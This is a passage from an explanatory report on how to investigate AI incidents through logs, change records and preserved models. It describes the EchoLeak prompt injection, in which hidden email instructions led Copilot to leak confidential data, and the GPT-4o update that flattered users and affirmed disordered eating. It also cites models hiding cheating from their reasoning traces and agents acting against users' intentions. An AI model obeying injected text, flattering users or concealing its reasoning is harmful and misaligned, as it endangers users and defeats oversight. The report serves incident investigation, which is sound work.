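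The victims' lawyers also failed to get the file from Tesla. In 2024 they recovered the computers from the police and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had experience extracting data from damaged Teslas. Tesla proposed switching the computer on to check its contents. The hacker objected strongly because starting it up can trigger software updates and other processes that put deleted files at risk. He worked from a forensic copy instead and within minutes found the data, along with confirmation that Tesla's servers had received the snapshot just after the crash.

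Tesla then told the court that it had had the data on its servers all along. This is hard to reconcile with testimony from an engineer and manager on its Autopilot team, who said someone had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and argued that the snapshot helped its defence because it proved an attentive driver would have had time to react. The victims' lawyers used the same data to argue that the car had failed to warn the driver. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% liable and awarded $243 million against it. The judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

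The lawsuit shows how much people harmed by an AI system may depend on its developer for records. These plaintiffs could get the data without Tesla only because the police had kept the car's computers. Someone harmed by a model that runs in a provider's data centre would have no hardware to give a hacker. Even for cars, this kind of recovery may no longer be possible, since greentheonly says Tesla has tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. One lawsuit can't establish how often developers fail to produce records, however, and Tesla says it has supplied similar data in other cases.

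Even without a dispute, companies can be unable to see each other's records. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts in December 2025. It says confidentiality clauses typically keep the companies that build and deploy an AI system from seeing one another's data, so nobody can trace whether a fault came from the original model, later training, the surrounding software or the way a customer used it. These points gathered support in discussion, but the summary gives no figures on how common such clauses are.

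### Innocent loss and deliberate destruction

No court or investigator in these cases found that anyone had destroyed a record to hide something. The Tesla case came closest to such a finding. Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla's failure to produce the snapshot was intentional, but she ordered the company to repay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data. The plaintiffs' lawyers still think the failure was deliberate.

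Timing is probably the most useful clue to whether a record was deleted to hide something. Boeing's video disappeared months before anyone had a reason to want it, so there is little ground for suspicion. Tesla's cars delete their own copies as standard practice, so that deletion looks innocent too, even though it came moments after a fatal crash. If an employee later deleted the server's copy by hand, that would be more suspicious, because someone would have had to choose to delete it. It still wouldn't prove bad intent, as people also delete files by mistake or to free up space.

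Some cases fall between innocent and dishonest loss. A company might choose a short retention window because old records could embarrass it, and every deletion after that is automatic and looks innocent. People can also exploit an innocent fault. An employee who knew about the Copilot gap could have read confidential files before leaving for a competitor without the files' names appearing in the log. But the same gap could arise by chance, so a missing file name did not prove dishonesty.

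Information may never enter the record if people are afraid to share it. Some Boeing workers told the NTSB that they worried about reprisals or being seen as troublemakers if they spoke up. The investigators noted that such an environment would not have encouraged anyone who might have known more about the panel to say so.

### Records that survive but cannot be used

A complete log of a model's inputs and outputs may not explain why the model produced those outputs. To find out, an investigator usually wants to run the system again with one thing changed, which requires having the same system. The Future Society reports that investigators often cannot determine which system was involved, how it had been modified, or where else it might be running.

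AI providers also retire old models. A customer who uses a model over the internet never has a copy of it, so when the provider switches it off, the customer has logs but can't test them against the model. The provider may keep the model's files, but running them again requires suitable hardware and matching software. There may also be safety reasons not to run them, as with the model that OpenAI encrypted after the Hugging Face incident. Companies that use models with downloadable weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can avoid losing access to a model by saving a copy.

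A model can also change while its name stays the same. After the update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, a log that listed the model only as "GPT-4o" would not have shown which version had answered. OpenAI knew what it had changed but, as Ezell and colleagues recount, only suspected that the cause was a combination of changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. A proper test of three changes might mean training a model for each of the eight on-off combinations, so good records narrow the search for a cause but may not be enough to identify it.

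A system prompt is easier to lose than a model because it is plain text that an engineer can replace in seconds. When Grok kept bringing up South Africa, xAI still had a record of the prompt change that caused it and could identify the problem. Without that record, people might have spent weeks looking for a fault in the model. Ezell and colleagues note that a provider's system prompt may be absent when developers connect to a model directly from their own software. An investigator who tests a chatbot that way may be testing a different system from the one the public used.

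The circumstances may also have changed since the complaint. In an example from Ezell and colleagues, a customer service agent normally looks up a person's past orders but gives generic advice when it has reached its lookup limit. Someone who repeats the question on a quiet day will get a good answer and may wrongly conclude that the complaint was mistaken.

### Why the same input gives different outputs

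Even the same model, given the same instructions in the same circumstances, may produce a different answer, mainly because most AI services choose words partly at random. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, and the software converts token *i*'s score, *z<sub>i</sub>*, into a probability: exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*) over all tokens *j*, where *T* is a setting called the temperature. With only two candidates, scored 2 and 1, the software picks the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of picking the highest-scoring token approaches 100%.

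Small differences then spread, because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next. If a second run has a 99% chance of matching the original at each token, its chance of reproducing a 500-token answer in full is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%. With an agent, a different word can also change a command, which changes the results the agent gets back.

The random choices usually come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed. Someone who has recorded the seed can repeat the choices if everything else is identical, but customers of an online service often cannot see or set the seed.

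A model's output for the same prompt can vary even at a temperature of zero. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, but 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1. Such differences are usually tiny inside a model, but they can change the output when two tokens have almost the same score. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a group can change the order of addition. The output may therefore depend on how busy the server was, which a customer's own log would not include.

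For these reasons, running a system again is a poor substitute for saving the original output. If the caterer's agent buys a product with no allergen information once in every 1,000 orders, an investigator who repeats the order 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The investigator would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

Repeated runs can still help find causes. If the vendor had a working copy of the model, the original product listing, and both the old and new instructions, it could run the model several thousand times with each set of instructions and compare how often the agent bought the flour. In the invented case, neither the old instructions nor the original listing survived, so nobody could run that comparison.

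## Logging what a running AI system does

Since a rerun may not reproduce a failure, somebody has to save what the system did at the time. If a chatbot gets a date wrong, the question and answer may be enough. But an agent can take hundreds of steps between the user's request and the harm, including reading web pages, running commands and spending money. Different faults could lead to the same bad purchase, so the log needs enough detail for investigators to tell them apart.

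### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes of an incident and ask which records would reveal each one. They borrow the approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a pilot's mistake back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation.

System factors, such as the training data and feedback, training methods, system prompt and scaffolding, stay the same from one use of an agent to the next. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as an ambiguous request, a tool that is broken or has more access than the job requires, or instructions an attacker may have planted on a web page. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent handled these factors, though the term doesn't assume that an agent thinks like a person. For example, an agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code, or fail to understand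 that a subscription means charging the customer repeatedly. It might build its own card form when a safer one is available, or choose the right design but leave out the error handling.

These causes usually work together. In the caterer's case, the shortened instructions were a system factor, the missing allergen information was a contextual factor, and buying the flour anyway was a cognitive error. A different company could address each cause. The vendor could restore the missing line, the supplier could refuse listings without allergen information, and the AI provider could train the model to be more careful when safety data is missing. An investigator who had only the final order would see the cognitive error and might not look for the other causes.

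Ezell and colleagues then match causes to records. User prompts, outside content such as web pages, and details of the tools help reveal contextual factors. The system prompt, scaffolding logs and change logs help reveal system factors. Reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, and metadata such as times and session identifiers can help reveal all three kinds of cause. Settings such as the temperature and the seed are mainly useful for rerunning the system.

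This matching is a little too simple. Nobody can show that an agent misread a request without having the request, yet in the scheme user prompts are irrelevant to cognitive errors. Most findings come from comparing records, such as what a web page contained and what the model wrote about it.

Scaffolding logs are easy to forget because the model's own log can look complete without them. If the caterer's model received a listing with no allergen information, either the supplier had left it out or the scaffolding had dropped it while shortening the page. An investigator would need a copy of the page from before it was shortened to tell which. Investigators also need logs from any filters and from any second model that checks the first one's output.

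Ezell and colleagues also recommend recording the state of a tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it. If an item was already in the cart from an abandoned order, the agent may only have checked out. Some of this information never appears in the agent's inputs and outputs. For instance, screenshots from a browsing agent may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

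### EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that a team at Aim Labs described in 2025. An attacker could send someone an email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot took in the email, its model followed the instructions and revealed confidential data without the victim doing anything. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker's commands reach the model through material it reads. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues mention no attack on a real company, and under the OECD's definitions EchoLeak was a hazard unless someone used it to cause harm.

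Public information was enough to identify a likely cause of each kind, but only roughly. Copilot's scaffolding had not caught the malicious email on its way in or the confidential data on its way out. Copilot also had access to an inbox in which an outsider could place text. The model then followed the commands hidden in that text, but nobody outside Microsoft could tell whether it had failed to distinguish them from the user's own request or had distinguished them and complied anyway. The design of the filters was not public either, so outsiders could not tell whether a filter had examined the email and passed it or had never examined it.

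The right repair depends on what failed. The filter must be connected if it never ran, or improved if it ran and missed the email. If the model cannot distinguish instructions by their source, better filters may stop this email but not the next one with different wording.

Investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the output and the model's reasoning trace. Ezell and colleagues also ask for documentation and change logs for both the original defences and Microsoft's fix, so that investigators could judge how much risk remained. Copilot's audit log would have given limited help to customers who wondered whether anyone had used the flaw against them, because it omits the text of prompts and answers.

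### A sample log entry

The following entry records the step in which the caterer's agent bought the flour. The details are invented, and a real entry would contain the full texts.

| Field | Content | Investigator's question |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | 15 October 2026, 01:42:07.318 UTC | Did the agent order before or after the supplier corrected the listing? |
| Trace identifier | Task 7f3a-91c2, step 14 | Which other records belong to this order, and what happened just before? |
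| Versions | Exact version of the model that answered; instructions saved on 24 September; scaffolding 3.8.1 | Was the agent using the shortened instructions? |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7; seed not available | How closely could a rerun match the original? |
| Input | The instructions, the manager's request for the cheapest flour in stock, and the supplier's listing with a blank allergen field | Did the agent have the information it needed? |
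| Reasoning trace | "Blend 20418 is the cheapest per kilo and in stock." | What reason did the model give? |
| Tool call | Place order: product 20418, six 16 kg sacks, £57.60 | What exactly did the agent try to do? |
| Result | Order 88127 accepted; cart empty before this step | Did the supplier's system do what the agent asked? |
| Permissions | Kitchen manager's account; may spend £250 without approval; nobody approved this order | Was the agent allowed to do this, and did a person have a chance to stop it? |

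The input field should contain the texts themselves. By the next morning, a link to the supplier's listing would have led to the corrected page. A version number for the instructions would not have recovered the old text, because the vendor had saved the new text over it.

A timestamp on every step would have spared the investigators of the Hugging Face incident from having to estimate when most actions took place.

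With this entry, an investigator could see within minutes that the instructions didn't mention allergens and that the field was blank. A search for other orders since 24 September with a blank field would probably find the order for the flour that the cook sent back. The entry can't show why the engineer cut the line or what was in the sack, so the investigator would need the vendor's change log and the supplier's records to find out.

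### Describing an incident as a trajectory

A single log entry covers only one step. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what a report on an attack against an agent should contain. They argue that it should describe the incident's trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of reasoning, tool calls, memory use and messages that led to it. They put more weight on memory, delegation and communication between agents than Ezell and colleagues do.

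Some agents keep notes that carry over from one task to the next. If an attacker plants a false note on Monday and the agent acts on it on Friday, Friday's log may contain the note but not its origin. An investigator therefore also needs a record of every change to the agent's memory. Recording the version number may be enough for outside data that has one, but Pustozerova and colleagues recommend saving a full copy of any memory the agent can change.

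It is harder to work out who started an action when a person gives a task to one agent and that agent passes part of it to another. Pustozerova and colleagues want logs to include the whole chain and to identify, for each tool call, whether the agent acted under a user's identity or its own. OpenAI's package server could not provide this information because many agents shared one set of login details. The experts' list also includes the authentication tokens that agents use, which work much like passwords. Saving these in readable form would be dangerous. It would be safer to save a fingerprint, a code computed from the token that cannot practically be turned back into it. Two companies could still compare fingerprints to discover that they had seen the same token.

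Pustozerova and colleagues also distinguish what an agent's designers allow it to do from what it does in a particular run. Suppose an agent writes code that exposes private data. If a person approved the code before it ran, the investigation should cover what that person saw and understood. If the agent ran the code without approval, nobody checked it first. The design may allow both, so the log has to include any approvals.

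Agents working together can cause harm even when every part behaves as intended. A note on OpenAI's package server, for example, looked harmless by itself. It is still unclear how much activity before and after an incident investigators need to see.

Both frameworks rest largely on expert judgement. Neither group gave investigators different sets of records to see which led them to the right cause. In the Hugging Face investigation, extra transcripts corrected a mistaken belief, which is some evidence that fuller logs help, but this was one unusual case.

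### What each company can see

Writing the whole sample entry might take more than one company. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares logs kept by the company that operates an agent with logs kept by the providers of its tools. In the caterer's case, the operating side is split between the AI provider, which developed and runs the model, and the vendor, which supplies the agent built on it.

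The AI provider handles all of the model's inputs and outputs. It can log the exact model version and the full reasoning trace, which it might not share with customers. But it can't see what the scaffolding removed from a web page before the model received it, or whether a filter later blocked the model's output. The provider learns whether an order succeeded only if the vendor's software passes the result back to the model. It may not know that the buyer is a school kitchen.

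The vendor has the best view of the individual run and can log the manager's request, the original listing, every tool call and the agent's permissions. But it can't see how the provider trained the model and may not notice when the provider changes it. It also can't see inside the supplier's systems, so it can't tell whether someone forgot to fill in the allergen field or a database fault hid the contents.

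Because the supplier has records of orders from all its customers, it may be the only company able to notice that agents from several vendors are buying the same unlabelled blend. But like any tool provider, it sees only an agent's use of its own service. It doesn't have the manager's request or the model's reasoning, and it may not know that the buyer is an agent.

Chan and colleagues suggest that agents carry identifiers to solve this last problem. The identifier could be a header, a line of information sent with a request to an online service. A unique identifier could link the order to a particular agent, its user and the companies behind it. Tool providers have their own reasons to keep logs, such as preventing abuse, so their records may exist even when the deploying company has kept none.

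Overlap between the logs can help locate a fault. If the vendor's log contains an order for six sacks and the supplier's contains one for sixty, the fault probably lies between the two systems. Matching such records across companies can be difficult, because each company may use its own identifiers and clocks.

Users also hold some of the evidence, such as which accounts they gave the agent access to and which software they had installed. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to share these details voluntarily, either in advance or when something goes wrong.

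This assumes that a company runs the agent for its users. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer takes over most of these roles and may keep no log. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out computing power could help oversee large deployments of this kind. Small ones would be much harder to notice.

### Common formats for logs

Logs from different products are easier to compare when they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its own activity, is developing common names for records of generative AI activity. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation, such as a call to a model or a run of an agent.

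OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out the fields for an agent run. A span must always include the type of operation and the name of the AI provider. Where they are available, it must also include the agent's identifier and version, a conversation identifier, the name of the requested model and any seed included in the request. The temperature, the number of tokens and the name of the model that answered are recommended. A customer might request "gpt-4" and get an answer from "gpt-4-0613". Logging the second name helps to identify the version, but it can't reveal a change the provider makes under the same name.

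By default, these spans leave out the system instructions and the input messages, which an investigator would most want to read. Somebody has to switch those fields on. An older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* gives reasons that include privacy, because users may enter sensitive information, and practical limits on the size of the data. These are good reasons, but the vendor could follow the conventions and still have no copy of the shortened instructions or the manager's request. Its log might show only that a certain version of the agent ran at 01:42, used a few thousand tokens and finished normally.

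The conventions are not yet stable. Their status is "Development", and the project has moved them to their own repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the old page. The software company TrueFoundry reports that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026. Under the version before the move, existing logging tools should keep their old field names by default, so two products may follow different versions. A company that keeps such logs for years should also record which version it used.

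ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, are preparing standard 24970 on AI system logging. It deals more with the logging system as a whole than with field names. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists a timestamp, a source, an event type, the data itself and a severity level as possible parts of a log entry. Ordinary operation (including user requests and their outcomes), automated monitoring and human oversight can each trigger an entry. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from a German engineering association, adds that logs must cover how the system handled an error, including any retries, fallbacks and notices to the user.

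Under the draft, organisations should also document, where applicable, how accurate their timestamps are and how the system responds when its log memory is overloaded. The second requirement could prevent some records from being lost, because an engineer who has to write down that the log erases its oldest entries when full may decide to add storage.

A weakness of the draft is that it lets organisations choose which events to log based on their own risk assessments. Its introduction acknowledges that people "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". If the vendor had considered the risk of overspending but not of allergies, it might save the price of every order and discard the listings. Logging by default protects against such mistakes but produces larger logs.

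The vote on this draft closed in February 2026. In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the standard had reached its final draft but was not finished. A related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage. Both are relevant to the EU's AI Act, which requires logs for high-risk systems. But the appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

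### Reasoning traces as evidence

A reasoning trace sometimes explains well what the model did, as when an OpenAI agent described the secret message board in plain terms. But Ezell and colleagues, citing 2023 work by Turpin and others, caution that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

The trace in the sample entry mentions only price and stock. The model may have ignored the blank allergen field, or the field may have influenced its choice without appearing in the trace. Likewise, if a trace from EchoLeak did not mention the hidden instructions, the model might still have recognised them as foreign. A trace that discussed them would be stronger evidence, because it would at least show that the model had singled them out.

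Training can make traces less informative. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Baker and others that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the developer trained the model this way, and the activity log won't contain that information.

A trace is probably most useful for suggesting explanations that the investigator can test. If the trace suggests that the agent chose the flour because of its price, the investigator can rerun the step many times with a higher price, and again with "contains nuts" in the allergen field. If the agent still buys the flour despite the warning, the blank field was not the only problem.

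### The size of full logs

Pustozerova and colleagues recommend saving an agent's full context, meaning all the text and other data available to the model as it works. They list the volume of data as an unsolved problem but give no figures. The volume can grow roughly with the square of the number of steps, because agents often send the whole history of a task back to the model at every step. If each step adds *k* tokens, the input at step *i* is *ik* tokens long, and a log that saves every input in full contains *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens after *n* steps.

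If an agent takes 500 steps of 2,000 tokens each and logs its full context at every step, its log comes to about 250 million tokens, or roughly a gigabyte of text at four bytes per token. Logs from 1,200 such agents, about as many as used OpenAI's message board in July, would take up 1.2 terabytes.

Nearly all of that is repetition. If the software saves each new piece of text once and refers back to it, one run takes up about 4 megabytes and all 1,200 take up about 5 gigabytes. The log must then record which pieces the model received at each step, because scaffolding may drop or summarise older material when the history gets too long. At 200 kilobytes each, 500 screenshots take up 100 megabytes, 25 times as much as the text of the run.

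Chan and colleagues describe ways to log less, such as saving summaries or samples, or recording only actions above a certain level of significance. They suggest logging more detail where the risks are higher. A significance threshold saves a lot of space, but precursors to an incident often look insignificant at the time, and few companies would set the threshold low enough to record a £57.60 order of flour.

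Even a complete log may be hard to read, as OpenAI's outside investigators found. Pustozerova and colleagues also point out that when an agent uses a browser, the log may record only that it clicked on a certain part of the screen, while an investigator needs to know that it clicked the "approve" button. It is best to save the button's label when the agent clicks it, since the website may look different by the time anyone investigates.

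## Documenting how a model was built, tested and changed

The sample log entry shows that the caterer's agent was working from the shortened instructions, but not whether anyone tried the new version first or why the model bought food with no allergen information. People made the relevant choices weeks or months before the purchase, and an investigator can learn about them only if the companies documented their work.

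### Records from before a release

An investigator would start with a model's training data, but may also need the instructions the developer gave to the people who rated the model's answers. The AI Incident Database attributes one chatbot's offensive remarks about minority groups to "distributional bias", which roughly means that its data was skewed. Ezell and colleagues point out that better records could support a more precise finding, for instance that the developer's instructions had biased the ratings.

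A dataset's name is a poor record of its contents, because teams keep adding, correcting and deleting examples under the same name. Data versioning software records what the dataset contained when it was used. It saves a list of every file with a fingerprint of its contents, so that anyone can detect a later change. A fingerprint can't restore the old file, so somebody must also keep the files. Storing the first copy and then only the changes saves space. If a team changes 1% of a dataset every week for a year, this takes up about 1.5 times the space of one full copy, compared with 52 times for a full copy every week.

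The training settings include the starting model and the learning method. Methods can have side effects. Ezell and colleagues cite 2024 work by Yang and others, who found that some direct edits to a model made it worse on several benchmarks. Developers also need to save the reward signals (scores that steer training towards some answers and away from others) and the weight they gave each signal.

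Evaluation results mislead when a team keeps only the good ones. Suppose a flawed model has a 5% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If a team trains up to 20 flawed versions and releases the first to pass, the chance that one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. The released model's file then contains one pass, and a reviewer would need the records of the discarded versions to see that the pass is weak evidence of safety.

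System prompts are easy to save in full, and some are public, but readers can only guess why a passage was added unless the developer records the reason. In September 2024 Anthropic added a passage to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's system prompt that told the model not to describe news from after its training cutoff as unverified or as rumour. Ezell and colleagues suggest that the model's answers about recent events may have been confusing users, but they can't be sure. A change log should therefore give the reason for each change as well as its date and author. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep one for every new model version, covering the data, feedback and learning methods behind the update and any changes to the scaffolding.

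### Following a run identifier

These records usually sit in different systems, and a run identifier links them. The training software creates this unique label when a run starts and attaches it to everything the run uses or produces, much as a trace identifier labels the records of one task.

Suppose the AI provider in the caterer's case wants to know why its model ignored the blank allergen field. The log entry gives the exact version of the model, and the provider's register shows that training run R-2291 produced that version. The run's record gives its settings, its reward signals and the fingerprint of its dataset, version 12 of a collection of practice shopping tasks. According to the dataset's change log, an engineer preparing version 12 removed the allergen fields from the practice product pages to shorten them. The model had therefore practised on thousands of purchases in which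 missing allergen information made no difference to its reward.

The evaluation results under R-2291 include a high score for shopping and a tester's remark that the model "doesn't seem to read labels". The release record names the manager who approved the version and gives the shopping score as the reason for approving it. The investigator can therefore ask that manager about the tester's remark.

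Anyone who finds the fault in version 12 can also look up every other run that used that version, and so find every other model that may behave the same way.

A single missing detail can prevent the provider from tracing the problem. If the log gave only the name of the model family, the provider couldn't tell which run to examine. If the tester had posted the remark in a chat without the run identifier, the provider would probably never have found it. Even with complete records, the provider would have only a suspected cause. To confirm it, the provider would have to retrain the model with the allergen fields restored and compare the results.

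Users can sometimes provide the first piece of information needed to trace a problem. Ezell and colleagues note that people who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation identifier, which lets the company find the relevant logs. The company holds the other records needed to trace the problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is one of the few releases for which part of this internal history is public. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Willison (2025) called that explanation "relatively thin" but compared the follow-up to a good postmortem of a service outage.

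The follow-up, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that engineers often test many small adjustments to training separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate it. The April update combined several changes, including some intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

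A simplified example shows how separate tests can miss this. Let the total reward be *R* = (1 − *w*)*p* + *wu*, where *p* is the primary signal, *u* is a signal that favours agreeable answers, and *w* is the weight on *u*. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on *p* and 0.4 on *u*, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The frank answer earns the higher reward as long as *w* is below 0.375. A change that raises *w* from 0 to 0.2 looks harmless when tested alone, and so does a second change of the same size. Together they raise *w* to 0.4, and training begins to favour flattery. An investigator would need OpenAI's actual reward weights to check this explanation, and OpenAI has not published them.

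OpenAI's automated evaluations of the combined model covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might cause and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of users on the old model. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

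The results generally looked good, but the A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to training. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will also score well on them, so the good result was weaker evidence than it seemed.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, a step it informally calls a "vibe check". Some felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with employees, reports more specific criticism from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found that the candidate, known internally as HH, was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three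 employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test results. Or OpenAI's account may understate how clear the warning was. Dated test notes and the messages from that channel would probably show which explanation is right, but neither is public.

OpenAI knew it had to choose between good test results and the testers' subjective doubts. It launched the model, and says it did so because users who had tried it responded positively. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that management was putting engagement first. These explanations overlap, since the A/B test partly measured how much people used the model. OpenAI does not name the people who made the decision.

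The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated going hungry, and ChatGPT provided them. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

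ChatGPT users could therefore have used at least three configurations in under a week: the old model, the new model with its original prompt, and the new model with the emergency prompt. Someone investigating a harmful conversation from that Monday would need its exact time and OpenAI's change log to know which configuration had produced it. It is also unclear from outside which model OpenAI restored. The Decoder describes it as the March version, *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names a version from November 2024, and OpenAI's account refers only to the previous version.

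### What a decision record might have changed

OpenAI later said that launching the update was the wrong decision. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its launch. It admitted that it had failed to announce the update in advance, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to list known limitations even for small updates.

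OpenAI has committed to explicitly approving a model's behaviour before each launch, weighing both numbers and testers' impressions. This probably requires some written record, but OpenAI doesn't specify what it should contain. A useful record would set out the options, the evidence on each side, the objections in the objectors' own words, the decision, who made it, and what result would make that person reverse it.

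Such a record could have made the doubts harder to dismiss, though it might not have stopped the launch, since the people in charge apparently knew about the doubts and went ahead anyway. A tester who has to write more than "feels off" will probably include a few examples. Somebody could have turned those examples into a quick test, such as giving both models a hundred mistaken opinions and counting how often each one agreed. That would have taken perhaps a day and given the testers a number to set against the A/B results.

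A written condition for reversal might also have saved some time over the weekend, because staff would have known which complaints to look for. The time saved would have been modest, since OpenAI noticed the problem within about two days.

The record would have been most useful afterwards. OpenAI wrote in May, when it already knew the outcome, that the testers' impressions had been "hinting at something important". A note written before the launch would show how strong the hint had seemed at the time. It would also help the next team that received a vague warning about a model with excellent scores, especially if the people who remembered the events of April had left.

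People might write such records defensively. A manager who expects lawyers to read the file may leave out the objections, or make the decision in a meeting and write down only the result. Using the records to punish people for honest misjudgements would make this more likely.

### Model cards and system cards

The public usually sees only a summary of this material. A model card briefly describes a model's intended uses, performance and limitations. A system card covers the wider product, including its safeguards and the safety tests the developer ran before release. Investigators can get basic facts from both. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports link to these cards instead of repeating their contents.

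Cards seldom include the reward weights, the discarded runs or the arguments about whether to launch. Developers have commercial reasons to keep some of this private, and a full account would be far too long for most readers. Cards can also become outdated. OpenAI says it describes its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches", which would not normally include an update it considered too subtle to announce. Even if a card was accurate when GPT-4o launched in May 2024, a reader could learn very little from it about the model ChatGPT was using a year later.

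### Keeping old models

Investigators who have a saved copy of the model can test an explanation instead of relying only on written records. Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* in November 2025 that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

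Storing a model is cheap, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Keeping a model available to the public is much more expensive. Anthropic says this cost grows roughly in line with the number of models it serves, so it still retires old ones. Its page for developers, *Model deprecations*, acknowledges that researchers lose access when models are retired, though the company hopes to make old models public again at some point.

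Anthropic's reasons for promising to preserve model weights include research on past models, users' attachment to them, safety and the models' possible welfare. The company does not mention incident investigations, and the promise only partly meets investigators' needs. It does not cover the training data, the reward signals or the scaffolding. Nor does it clearly cover candidates that the company trained and rejected, or the intermediate versions, called checkpoints, that developers save during training. If an unwanted behavior appeared halfway through a training run, investigators would need the checkpoints from before and after it appeared.

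Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and keeps the answers with a report on the model's deployment. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The reports could help investigators if they include known problems. The interviews are probably less useful, because a model's account of its own training can't replace the training records.

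### Tracing misbehaviour to training

On 28 July 2026, a day before it agreed terms with OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such cases. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and examine the worst ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases at four large developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

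In the proposed investigations, outside researchers would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with the cause. METR says they need to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and interview staff. They also need complete transcripts or the environments in which the agents worked. They should be able to search the training data with an AI classifier, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred during training. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

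For still more thorough work, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data, train again and see whether the behaviour disappears. Removing suspect parts one at a time takes far fewer training runs than testing every combination, but it can fail when either of two causes is enough to produce the behaviour, because removing one leaves the other in place. This approach would work in the GPT-4o example above, because the flattery depends on both changes.

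Except for staff interviews, these requests all depend on what the developer kept. Nobody can rerun a deleted model, search an overwritten dataset, or repeat a training run whose settings are lost. Interviews are limited because people forget and leave, and hindsight affects what they remember.

In the Hugging Face case, METR's investigators could describe in detail how the agents behaved in July. They had much less opportunity to find out how training had produced that behavior, because they had no access to the main model or to the earlier incidents in training.

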